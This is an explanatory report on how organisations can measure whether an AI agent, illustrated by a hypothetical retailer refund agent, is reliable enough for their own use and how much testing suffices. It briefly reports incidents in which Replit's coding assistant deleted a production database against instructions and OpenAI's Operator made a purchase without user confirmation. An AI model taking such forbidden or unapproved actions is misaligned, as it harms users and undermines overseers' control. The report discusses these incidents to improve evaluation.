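# How deployers can test whether an AI agent is reliable enough for their own use, and how much testing is enough

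## The deployer's question and the example used here

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools and acting with limited direct supervision. When a chatbot drafts a letter, a person decides what to do with the draft. An agent settling a customer's complaint can look up the order, read the refund policy, write to the customer and send the money back before any employee has seen the case. This independence saves labour but also creates risk, because a mistake may send money to the wrong person instead of just producing a bad draft.

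An organisation that wants to use an AI agent has to find out whether the agent will do the job reliably on its own cases, with its own data and under its own rules. It also has to decide how much testing is enough. Both problems are harder than they look, and researchers who have worked on them for several years still disagree about what a satisfactory answer would be.

### The parts of an agent and the parties around it

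The word "agent" has no settled definition. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on an October 2025 workshop of over 40 experts at the Brookings Institution, where the definition was the first theme. Some definitions are based on tool use, others on the ability to perceive, plan and act, and others require the system to keep learning. Tabassi and colleagues advise treating agency as a matter of degree. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues had already done so in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023. They consider a system more agentic if it can achieve harder goals, operate in more complex environments, cope better with the unexpected, and work with less human help.

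*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. It included only systems that could, among other things, reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and change something in their environment. For a deployer, whether a system counts as an agent matters less than what it can do without asking, because a test has to cover each of those actions.

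A present-day agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot issue a refund by itself. It becomes an agent through the software around it, called the scaffold or, by some writers, the harness. When a customer's message arrives, the scaffold passes it to the model with the company's instructions and a list of available tools, such as the order database and the payment system. If the model outputs a request to look up an order, the scaffold does so, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final reply or the scaffold reaches some limit. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent therefore tests the model and the scaffold together.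 Two companies can build agents of quite different quality on the same model.

Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, which trains the model and so sets its broad capabilities, from the system deployer, which builds and operates the larger system on top of it, and from the user, who starts a particular session and gives it a goal. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the developer because it trained the underlying model, GPT-4. OpenAI also ran the infrastructure that connected the model to tools, while another company wrote the app, its instructions and its email template, so the two share the role of deployer. The user is the customer who wants a meeting arranged.

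The scheme becomes awkward when a company buys a finished agent from a vendor, because both would then be deployers. The EU's AI Act separates the two roles. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page containing the Act's definitions, defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for private use. This usage suits a buyer's problem better. Here, the deployer is the organisation that sets up the agent for a particular use and operates it, whether it built the agent or bought it, and the developer is the organisation that trained the model.

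A task is one case for the agent to handle, with known inputs and a criterion of success. A run is one attempt at a task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). Testers repeat runs because the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The grader decides whether a run succeeded, and may be a program, a person or another AI model. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the criterion. A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, used to compare systems.

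### An open question since 2023

The deployer's question comes from Section 4.1 of the OpenAI white paper, which calls for either the deployer or the user to assess thoroughly whether an agent suits the intended use. This means that the agent can do the task reliably across the full range of conditions it is likely to meet. The one exception is low-stakes use, where an agent may be less reliable if the interface makes that clear to users.

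Whether the "either ... or" holds depends on the user. A professional who uses an agent at work may be well placed to judge it. A shopper who writes to a refund agent is also a user in the paper's sense, but she sees only one conversation and can't test the agent, so the whole duty falls on the deployer.

Shavit and colleagues set this duty but say that nobody quite knows how to fulfil it. They call agent evaluation a young field "with more questions than answers". Rare errors compound over a long series of actions, and the world contains many situations that no tester anticipates, a problem that had already delayed self-driving cars. They give some advice on testing subtasks separately, but mainly recommend running the agent from start to finish in conditions as close as possible to those in which it will be used. Until better methods exist, they add, deployers may have to rely on other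 safeguards, such as human approval of high-stakes actions.

The section ends with a list of open questions. The first is how deployers and users can measure an agent's reliability in their own use case, and what constitutes "sufficient" evaluation. Some of the other questions on the list show why this one is hard to answer quickly.

One question concerns failures that emerge only when agent and user interact. Suppose a customer describes the wrong parcel and the agent takes the description at face value. Neither has done anything very strange, but the agent refunds goods that arrived intact. A test with only accurate customer messages would never have produced this error. Another question is which kinds of failure no evaluation can be expected to find, given how varied real settings are. "Sufficient" testing can't mean finding every failure beforehand, because no deployer could do that.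 A further question is which tests the developer should run so that each deployer doesn't have to. The suggested checks are ones that are useful everywhere, such as whether the system tends to act in line with its user's goals. How law and official guidance divide these duties is a separate matter.

This question was posed when GPT-4 was the leading example of a capable model, and the later literature gives little support to the idea that better models have made it less pressing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in practice. Tabassi and colleagues compare the field to the age of the Wright brothers, with impressive demonstrations under controlled conditions and much less evidence of sustained dependability outside them. They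 conclude that benchmarks cannot replace trials in the setting where the agent will work. This conclusion comes from a workshop rather than an experiment, but it is consistent with some well-known incidents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had judged these agents capable. The incidents don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that an agent can fail in this way after a favourable assessment.

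In the meantime, deployers mostly test informally. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or in a pilot. Reliability was the greatest development challenge. Human evaluation was the main check for 74% of the deployed agents, and 75% of teams had brought an agent to real users without formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable ones existed and partly because it was difficult to make their own. These teams relied on expert feedback or compared two versions of the agent in live use. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, gathered the data between April and November 2025, and warn against reading the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

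More recent work has tried to make the question more precise by including human oversight and cost. *READY or Not* (2026), a study by Scale AI and academic partners, tests whether an agent can meet a required level of reliability while keeping both at acceptable levels. In the study's test on clinical audits, two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone offered substantially different trade-offs between reliability and oversight. On this view, whether an agent is reliable enough depends on how much checking the deployer will pay for.

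### The retailer's refund agent

This report uses the invented example of a retailer that receives 10,000 customer requests a month. Of these, 4,000 concern order status or a change of address. Another 4,500 are refund requests that the written policy settles. For example, if the customer returned the goods within the allowed period, the retailer only has to confirm this and pay. The remaining 1,500 are disputed refunds, in which the customer claims that a parcel never came or that an item arrived broken, and somebody has to weigh the claim. A vendor offers an agent that would handle all three kinds of request, and reports that it succeeds 94% of the time.

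If the report is honest, some version of this agent met some criterion of success in 94% of its runs on some collection of customer-service tasks. That is enough reason for the retailer to take the product seriously and pay for a trial. If the agent succeeded at exactly the same rate on the retailer's own requests, it would fail on 600 a month, or about 20 a day.

Where those 600 would fall is another matter. The table shows two invented patterns, both of which give 94% overall.

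| Kind of request | Requests a month | Failures if spread evenly | Failures if concentrated in disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status and address changes | 4,000 | 240 (6%) | 60 (1.5%) |
| Refunds that policy settles | 4,500 | 270 (6%) | 90 (2%) |
| Disputed refunds | 1,500 | 90 (6%) | 450 (30%) |
| All requests | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 600 (6%) |

The vendor's single percentage is consistent with both the concentrated pattern and the even one. If the pattern is concentrated, the retailer could let the agent handle the first two kinds and keep its staff for the disputes. Splitting the work this way would help it much less if the pattern is even.

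The vendor may also have tested no disputed refunds at all. The 94% would then apply to at most 85% of the retailer's work. Even if the agent achieved 94% on that portion, its overall success rate could be anywhere from about 80%, if it got every dispute wrong, to about 95%, if it got them all right.

The retailer also doesn't know what the vendor counted as success. Anthropic gives a sample refund task in which the grader checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than a set amount, sent a confirmation and left the ticket marked as resolved. A vendor whose grader checked only that the ticket was marked as resolved would report a higher figure for the same agent, because it would count failures such as a refund to an unverified customer as successes. The percentage also gives equal weight to a misquoted delivery date and a payment sent to a fraudster.

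Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average also does not show whether an agent always fails on the same few tasks or fails at random at the same rate. If the same requests always failed, the retailer could send them to its staff, but it could not do that if any request might fail one day and succeed the next. The 94% could also mean 47 successes in 50 runs or 4,700 in 5,000, but the larger sample would be much stronger evidence.

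The retailer can ask the vendor about most of this: which tasks were tested and in what proportions, how many times each was run, which grader and which version of the model and scaffold were used, and whether a person stepped in during any of the runs. Public documents probably won't contain the answers. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they studied, and no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Those figures concern safety rather than success rates, and a buyer with a contract to offer may learn more than a researcher reading websites. But even a fully cooperative vendor could not say how the agent performs on this retailer's disputed refunds, with its customers and its policy, because nobody has yet run it on them.

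## What reliability means for an agent

In software and systems engineering, a system's reliability is how likely it is to carry out its function without failing, over a given length of time and in given operating conditions. The refund agent's function might be to check who the customer is and then settle every refund request as the written policy requires. Its operating conditions would include the retailer's order database, its payment system, the current policy and the way its customers write. The vendor's 94% comes with neither a stated function nor stated operating conditions, so the retailer can't yet read it as a claim about reliability.

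Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition applies to agents as it stands. It requires an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and they argue that agents in general have none of these. For example, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. They therefore present their own measurements as a substitute until the field develops the formal concepts.

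The engineering definition of reliability is much closer to being usable for one use in one company than for the field as a whole. The retailer knows what a wrong refund is, has records of past requests and chooses which tools the agent may use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use this definition in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* and require three things of any reliability claim: a definition of failure, a description of the conditions, and documented evidence for the exact configuration in use. They also count some refusals as reliable behaviour. By that standard, the retailer's agent acts reliably when it passes a claim to an employee because it lacks the information to decide it. The retailer would have to record how often this happens, because an agent that passed every request to an employee would never make a wrong decision but would save no work.

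### Capability, average success and repeated success

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, and average success is how often it succeeds across a set of tasks. Neither shows whether it will get the same task right every time. For example, suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times each, and both have an overall success rate of 90%. Agent A always solves nine of the tasks and always fails the tenth, while Agent B solves each task in 90% of its attempts.

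Two measures with similar names distinguish them. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks, so it comes close to measuring capability. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p and the runs are independent, the task contributes p^k to the average. Agent A's pass^5 is therefore (9 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.90, while agent B's is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

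| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 (at least one success in five) | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 (five successes in five) | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Agent B is more capable, since it eventually solves every task, but agent A is more consistent. The better choice depends on the job. If somebody can easily recognise a good result, as a programmer can by running tests on generated code, B can try again when it fails. A refund agent can't try again once it has sent the money. For that job, pass^5 is the chance that five customers with identical claims all get the right decision, and this measure favours agent A.

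Rabanser and colleagues credit the use of pass^k to Yao and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark, tau-bench, simulates customer service. The measure suits that setting because a company applying its policy should give the same answer to the same request, no matter who asks or when.

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each mixed task, its overall success rate is 50% and its pass^5 is about 0.34. Raising the overall rate to the fifth power would instead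 give 0.03. A deployer therefore can't work out pass^k from a published success rate and has to run the same tasks repeatedly.

### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Repeated success is only one part of dependability. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking treat reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means that the system behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change somewhat. Predictability means that people can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, means that its failures do limited damage. They leave deliberate attacks out of the study.

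They then define twelve measures, each between 0 and 1, with 1 as the best score.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the mean difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the mean edit distance between the runs' action sequences, as a share of the longer sequence |
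| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the mean ratio of standard deviation to average for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected tool failures ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with altered data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Success rate with reworded instructions ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
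| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over bands of confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of all success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident of the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no violation of a stated rule |
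| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the mean severity of the worst violation, over tasks that had one |

The outcome formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when an agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Agent A scores 1.0, because p is either 1 or 0 on each of its tasks, and agent B scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that failed every time would also score 1.0, so the score means little without the success rate. The score also tends to be slightly too high when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score about 0.2 on average instead of zero, because some tasks would have four or five matching results by chance.

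The measure that compares the mix of actions and the one that compares their sequence can give very different scores. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays on one run, but on another it checks the policy first, then looks up the order and pays. The mix of actions is identical, so the first measure gives 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in a sequence of three, so the second gives 0.33. An auditor who has to follow what the agent did might care about the change in sequence, but a customer wouldn't.

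An agent can also have good calibration but poor discrimination. If the refund agent succeeds 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case, its calibration is perfect. But its confidence is useless for deciding which cases an employee should check, because it is the same for good and bad decisions. The Brier score is meant to combine both qualities, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone as their summary of predictability, on which this agent would still get 0.91 out of 1. A deployer who wants to sort cases by confidence should therefore measure discrimination separately.

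To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtract the product from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of its tasks, always at medium severity, scores 0.99, even though it would break a rule in 200 of the retailer's requests each month. Because such a high score can still mean many violations, they recommend treating safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions.

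### What happened when 15 models took the tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used tau-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database and follows written rules. A tau-bench run succeeds only if the database ends up in the expected state. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

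Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Results can still vary, for instance because of how a provider's servers group requests and round numbers. In further runs, they changed the conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A program injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into 20% of tool calls. Another set of runs used renamed fields and different date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

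Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months of releases, although accuracy climbed steadily on both tau-bench and GAIA. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think tau-bench's structured setting may make steady behaviour easier to achieve, but they don't rule out differences in difficulty or in how they ran the tests.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but performed them in varying order. They also used very different amounts of computing on identical tasks, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of going about a task.

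Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but the experiment may overstate how well they handle faults. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiment ran that way, only about one fault in ten, or 2% of all calls, reached the agent as a lasting failure. An hour-long outage in a retailer's payment system would be a harder test.

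Rewording caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. Most of the leading models handled paraphrases with little loss on tau-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service agent has only a few valid courses of action, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on an open-ended question it can lead the agent to run the wrong search. This is mildly good news for the refund agent, though a disputed refund leaves more room for misreading than a change of address.

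The findings on predictability matter to a deployer who hopes to let the agent flag its own doubtful cases. Calibration has improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude family. Discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated or got worse. But even on tau-bench, all the agents were still severely overconfident, with only a modest improvement in newer Claude models. For most models, the runs in which the agent was most confident succeeded no more often than a random selection of runs. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the difference was modest. On this evidence, the retailer shouldn't use an agent's stated confidence to choose which refunds an employee reviews unless tests on its own cases have shown that the confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

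Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The retailer fears this kind of error, and it occurred in a simulation close to the retailer's own business.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another scaffold could give different results. A language model judged the violations and may have misjudged some. They also note that agents often need a temperature above zero to reach their best accuracy, so the experiments may overstate how consistent an agent in use would be. The study included only 26 airline tasks and tested no model released after May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the faults behind known incidents, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a database, before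 release. This is plausible, but nobody ran those tests on those agents at the time. The study is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than it is of how reliable any particular product will be.

### Errors over many steps

A small error rate at each step of an agent's work can add up. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. To succeed in 90% of such tasks, the agent could make only about one error every 950 steps. With a success rate of 0.99 per step, a shorter task, such as a refund that takes eight steps, would still succeed about 92% of the time.

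This calculation explains why long tasks are hard, and it has some support. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seem to struggle more to string together long sequences of actions than to carry out single steps. But the calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent cannot recover from an error, and both assumptions are doubtful.

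Errors are unlikely to be independent, and when they cluster in a few cases, the simple formula is too pessimistic. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth goes wrong at 10% of its steps, perhaps because the customer's account is unusual. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of the hundred-step tasks now succeed instead of 37%.

The formula can also be too optimistic. An agent's error rate may rise during a task because earlier mistakes stay in its record and affect later decisions. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat became erratic in long conversations in 2023, and that Microsoft responded by limiting their length. A per-step error rate measured on short tasks would not have predicted this. Multiplying error rates is also risky when a deployer is assessing safeguards. If an agent misses one fraudulent claim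 in ten and a second agent checks its work equally well, only one in a hundred would get past both if their errors were independent. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten.

Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the recent growth in the length of tasks agents can complete to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Correcting errors can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and it completes a hundred-step task about 90% of the time.

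However, whether an agent can recover depends on the error. A refund agent that opens the wrong order can go back and open the right one, but it can't take back a payment that has reached the wrong account. The pessimistic formula therefore fits irreversible steps best, and most tasks have only a few of those. How errors accumulate over long periods is still unknown, and Rabanser and colleagues list it as a question for future research. Until then, deployers do better to measure success on whole tasks of realistic length than to multiply the success rates of individual steps.

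### How the demanded success rate changes the result

METR's work on task length also shows how much the length of task an agent can handle depends on the success rate a deployer demands. METR first times human experts on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Both refer to the time a human would need, not the time the agent takes.

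METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5, as quoted in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. A user who accepts success half the time could give the same agent tasks more than five times as long as a user who wants four successes in five.

Few deployers would be content with 80% either, since the retailer would have 2,000 failures a month at that rate. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two values gives a horizon of roughly four minutes at 95% and half a minute at 99%. These extrapolations only illustrate how steep the decline might be, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend over time to those at 50% and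 80%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to distrust the extrapolation. The paper re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that fails one 25-minute task in five may therefore do little better on three-minute tasks. If so, a deployer would gain little reliability just by cutting the work into shorter pieces within that range.

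Later models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contains few very long tasks, and in many cases METR had to estimate how long a human would need. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

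None of these figures transfers directly to refunds. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier work. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. The ratio between the two GPT-5 horizons is more useful to a deployer than either length, because it suggests how much the choice of tasks narrows with stricter requirements.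 The range of suitable tasks may be several times smaller when an agent must be reliable enough to leave alone than when it only has to succeed usually.

### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Reliability has to be measured separately from accuracy as long as agents make mistakes, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ as agents A and B do. An agent that never failed would not need the separate measurement, since it would be perfectly consistent and right to be fully confident. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

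The objection is stronger for a deployer than this reply suggests. If agent B's success rate rose from 90% to 99% on every task, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.64 to 0.96 and its pass^5 from 0.59 to 0.95. The retailer's questions about order status don't get harder each year, even if benchmarks do. On simple, stable work like this, a better model may provide most of the reliability the deployer needs. The deployer would still have to confirm this, because a high success rate on tidy test cases doesn't show what happens when customers word their requests differently, and the few remaining failures might be the expensive ones.

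Another objection is that some of the four dimensions are not always desirable. A tool for generating ideas would be poor if it produced the same list every time, and an agent that always follows the same sequence of actions may be less able to get round an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say that practitioners can reweight the measures or leave some out. For example, they say a deployer might drop trajectory consistency, which measures how similar the mix and order of an agent's actions are from run to run.

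This answer is sensible, but it weakens the headline finding a little. The overall score that barely improved includes the order of actions and steady use of resources, which many deployers would care about much less than results. The answer also means that a deployer can't choose an agent by a single reliability score. The retailer has good reason to insist that identical claims get identical decisions, that a typo doesn't change the outcome and that refunds are for the right amount. It can probably ignore whether the agent reads the policy before or after looking up the order, as long as the agent does both before paying.

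## Describing the use case and drawing tests from it

Pan, Hong and Xie use records of self-driving cars to show how misleading a number can be without the failure definition, conditions and evidence that they require. Companies that test such cars in California must report every disengagement, which is an exit from autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that Zoox's rate was about seven times as high (0.593 per 1,000 miles against 0.083). The definition also limits what these figures show, because a disengagement need not involve a crash, and dangerous driving isn't counted if nobody takes over.

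Before running any tests, the retailer has to decide what it counts as a failure and describe the conditions the agent will operate in, because these determine what the tests should contain.

### From past requests to an operational profile

An operational profile lists the kinds of task a system will be given and how often each occurs. The software engineer John Musa set out the method in a 1993 article. In later slides, Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone system in which fax calls make up 15% of the work, answered voice calls to people without a pager make up 18%, and other tasks make up the rest. If testers draw their cases in these proportions, the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use.

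The retailer can build its profile from past requests. It might draw 2,000 at random from the last twelve months and have employees label each one by kind. The sample should cover the full year because a single month could fall in the January rush of returns. For an agent that reads free text, this label alone is too coarse, because two requests for the same refund can differ in ways that may affect whether the agent succeeds. Employees should also record whether the customer gives an order number, asks for two things at once or writes in a second language.

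Suppose the labels divide the three original kinds of request into six. Order status makes up 32% and address changes 8%. Refunds that policy settles remain at 45%. The disputed refunds split into parcels that never arrived (9%), items that arrived damaged (5.8%) and claims by impostors who have got into a customer's account (0.2%, or about 20 a month). A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain only about four impostor claims, so the retailer takes the 0.2% from its fraud records, which probably understate the true share.

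The profile is still a forecast, because employees handled those past requests and customers may write differently to a machine. Fraudsters may also repeat any trick that works on the agent. Very rare requests may not be worth testing. Musa lists reducing the number of little-used operations as one use of a profile, and the retailer could do this by sending such requests straight to an employee.

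### What counts as a failure and how bad it is

The retailer also needs to write down what counts as success for each kind of request. Pan, Hong and Xie want the definition of failure to cover wrong outcomes and also unacceptable processes, including breaches of policy or privacy and unauthorised actions. For a refund where policy determines the answer, success might mean that the right amount goes back to the card that paid, the customer gets an accurate message and no other order changes. The agent must also have verified the customer's identity before disclosing information or paying money. A run that skips this check should count as a failure even if the customer is genuine, because the same behaviour would pay an impostor.

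The statement also needs a rule for when the agent should hand a case to an employee. Handing over a case that the policy already settles is a failure, though a minor one.

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to rank failures. They list the ways a system can fail and record the cause and effect of each, how someone would notice it and what would prevent it. Pan, Hong and Xie adapt the method to AI and trace unsafe actions to causes such as ambiguous procedures, excessive permissions or a mistaken target. A short version for the refund agent might look like this.

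| Failure | Possible cause | How the retailer would notice | Can it undo the damage? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date given | Outdated courier data | Customer complains | Yes | Low |
| Valid refund refused | Agent misreads the return date | Customer complains, or silently leaves | Only if the customer complains | Medium |
| Refund promised against policy | Agent invents a rule | Customer demands the money | Sometimes | Medium |
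| Refund paid twice | Payment system times out and agent tries again | Accounts don't balance | Sometimes | Medium |
| Refund paid to an impostor | Agent skips the identity check | Account holder complains weeks later | Rarely | High |

The retailer should rate a false promise about money as more serious than a wrong delivery date, even though both are wrong information given in a chat, because a false promise can lead to a legal dispute. Pan, Hong and Xie recall that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and the dispute went to a Canadian tribunal.

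### Drawing the cases and weighting the results

If the retailer drew 400 test cases strictly in proportion, it would expect less than one impostor. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend testing representative conditions first, then probing the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. The retailer can do both in one test set if it draws extra cases of the rare and severe kinds and corrects for the oversampling afterwards. The table shows such a set with invented results.

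| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Test cases | Successes | Success rate | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 32% | 80 | 78 | 97.5% | 80 |
| Address change | 8% | 40 | 38 | 95% | 40 |
| Refund that policy settles | 45% | 120 | 114 | 95% | 225 |
| Parcel never arrived | 9% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 225 |
| Item arrived damaged | 5.8% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 174 |
| Claim by an impostor | 0.2% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
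| Total | 100% | 400 | 337 | 92.5% (weighted) | 754 |

The agent succeeded in 337 of the 400 cases, or 84%. This figure is too pessimistic as a forecast because disputes make up 40% of the test set but only 15% of real requests. To correct it, the retailer multiplies each kind's success rate by its share of real requests and adds up the results:

0.32 × 0.975 + 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.75 + 0.058 × 0.70 + 0.002 × 0.50 ≈ 0.925

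The weighted rate is the better forecast, but it would fall by only 0.1 percentage points if the agent paid every impostor. Suppose a successful impostor costs the retailer $400 and a wrong answer about an order costs $3 of an employee's time. The ten impostor failures would then cost $4,000 a month, and the 80 order-status failures $240. The retailer therefore needs a separate limit for each severe failure as well as a target for the overall rate. Extra impostor cases also leave fewer test cases for ordinary refunds, which affect the overall rate far more. Even 40 impostor cases give only a rough estimate of the true rate for impostors.

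The retailer should set these 400 cases aside before anybody configures the agent, and use other cases to adjust its instructions. If employees rewrite the instructions until all 400 cases pass, the score mainly shows that the instructions fit those cases. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem, for example when a customer's first message about a lost parcel is in one set and her reminder is in the other. Keeping all of a customer's messages in the same set prevents this. Once the retailer has changed the agent in response to a failure among the 400 cases, it needs new cases for the next final measurement.

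### Testing the parts and the whole

Tests that cover one subtask at a time take the least effort. Shavit and colleagues describe an early deployer that used GPT-4 to build an agent for troubleshooting problems on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. The deployer divided the agent's work into information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and created an evaluation for each. The retailer could similarly test whether its agent finds the right order, works out the right amount and applies the return period correctly. Such tests are quick, usually have one right answer and show where a fault lies. If there are too many subtasks to list, Shavit and colleagues suggest prioritizing high-risk actions such as financial transactions, which for the retailer means the call to the payment system.

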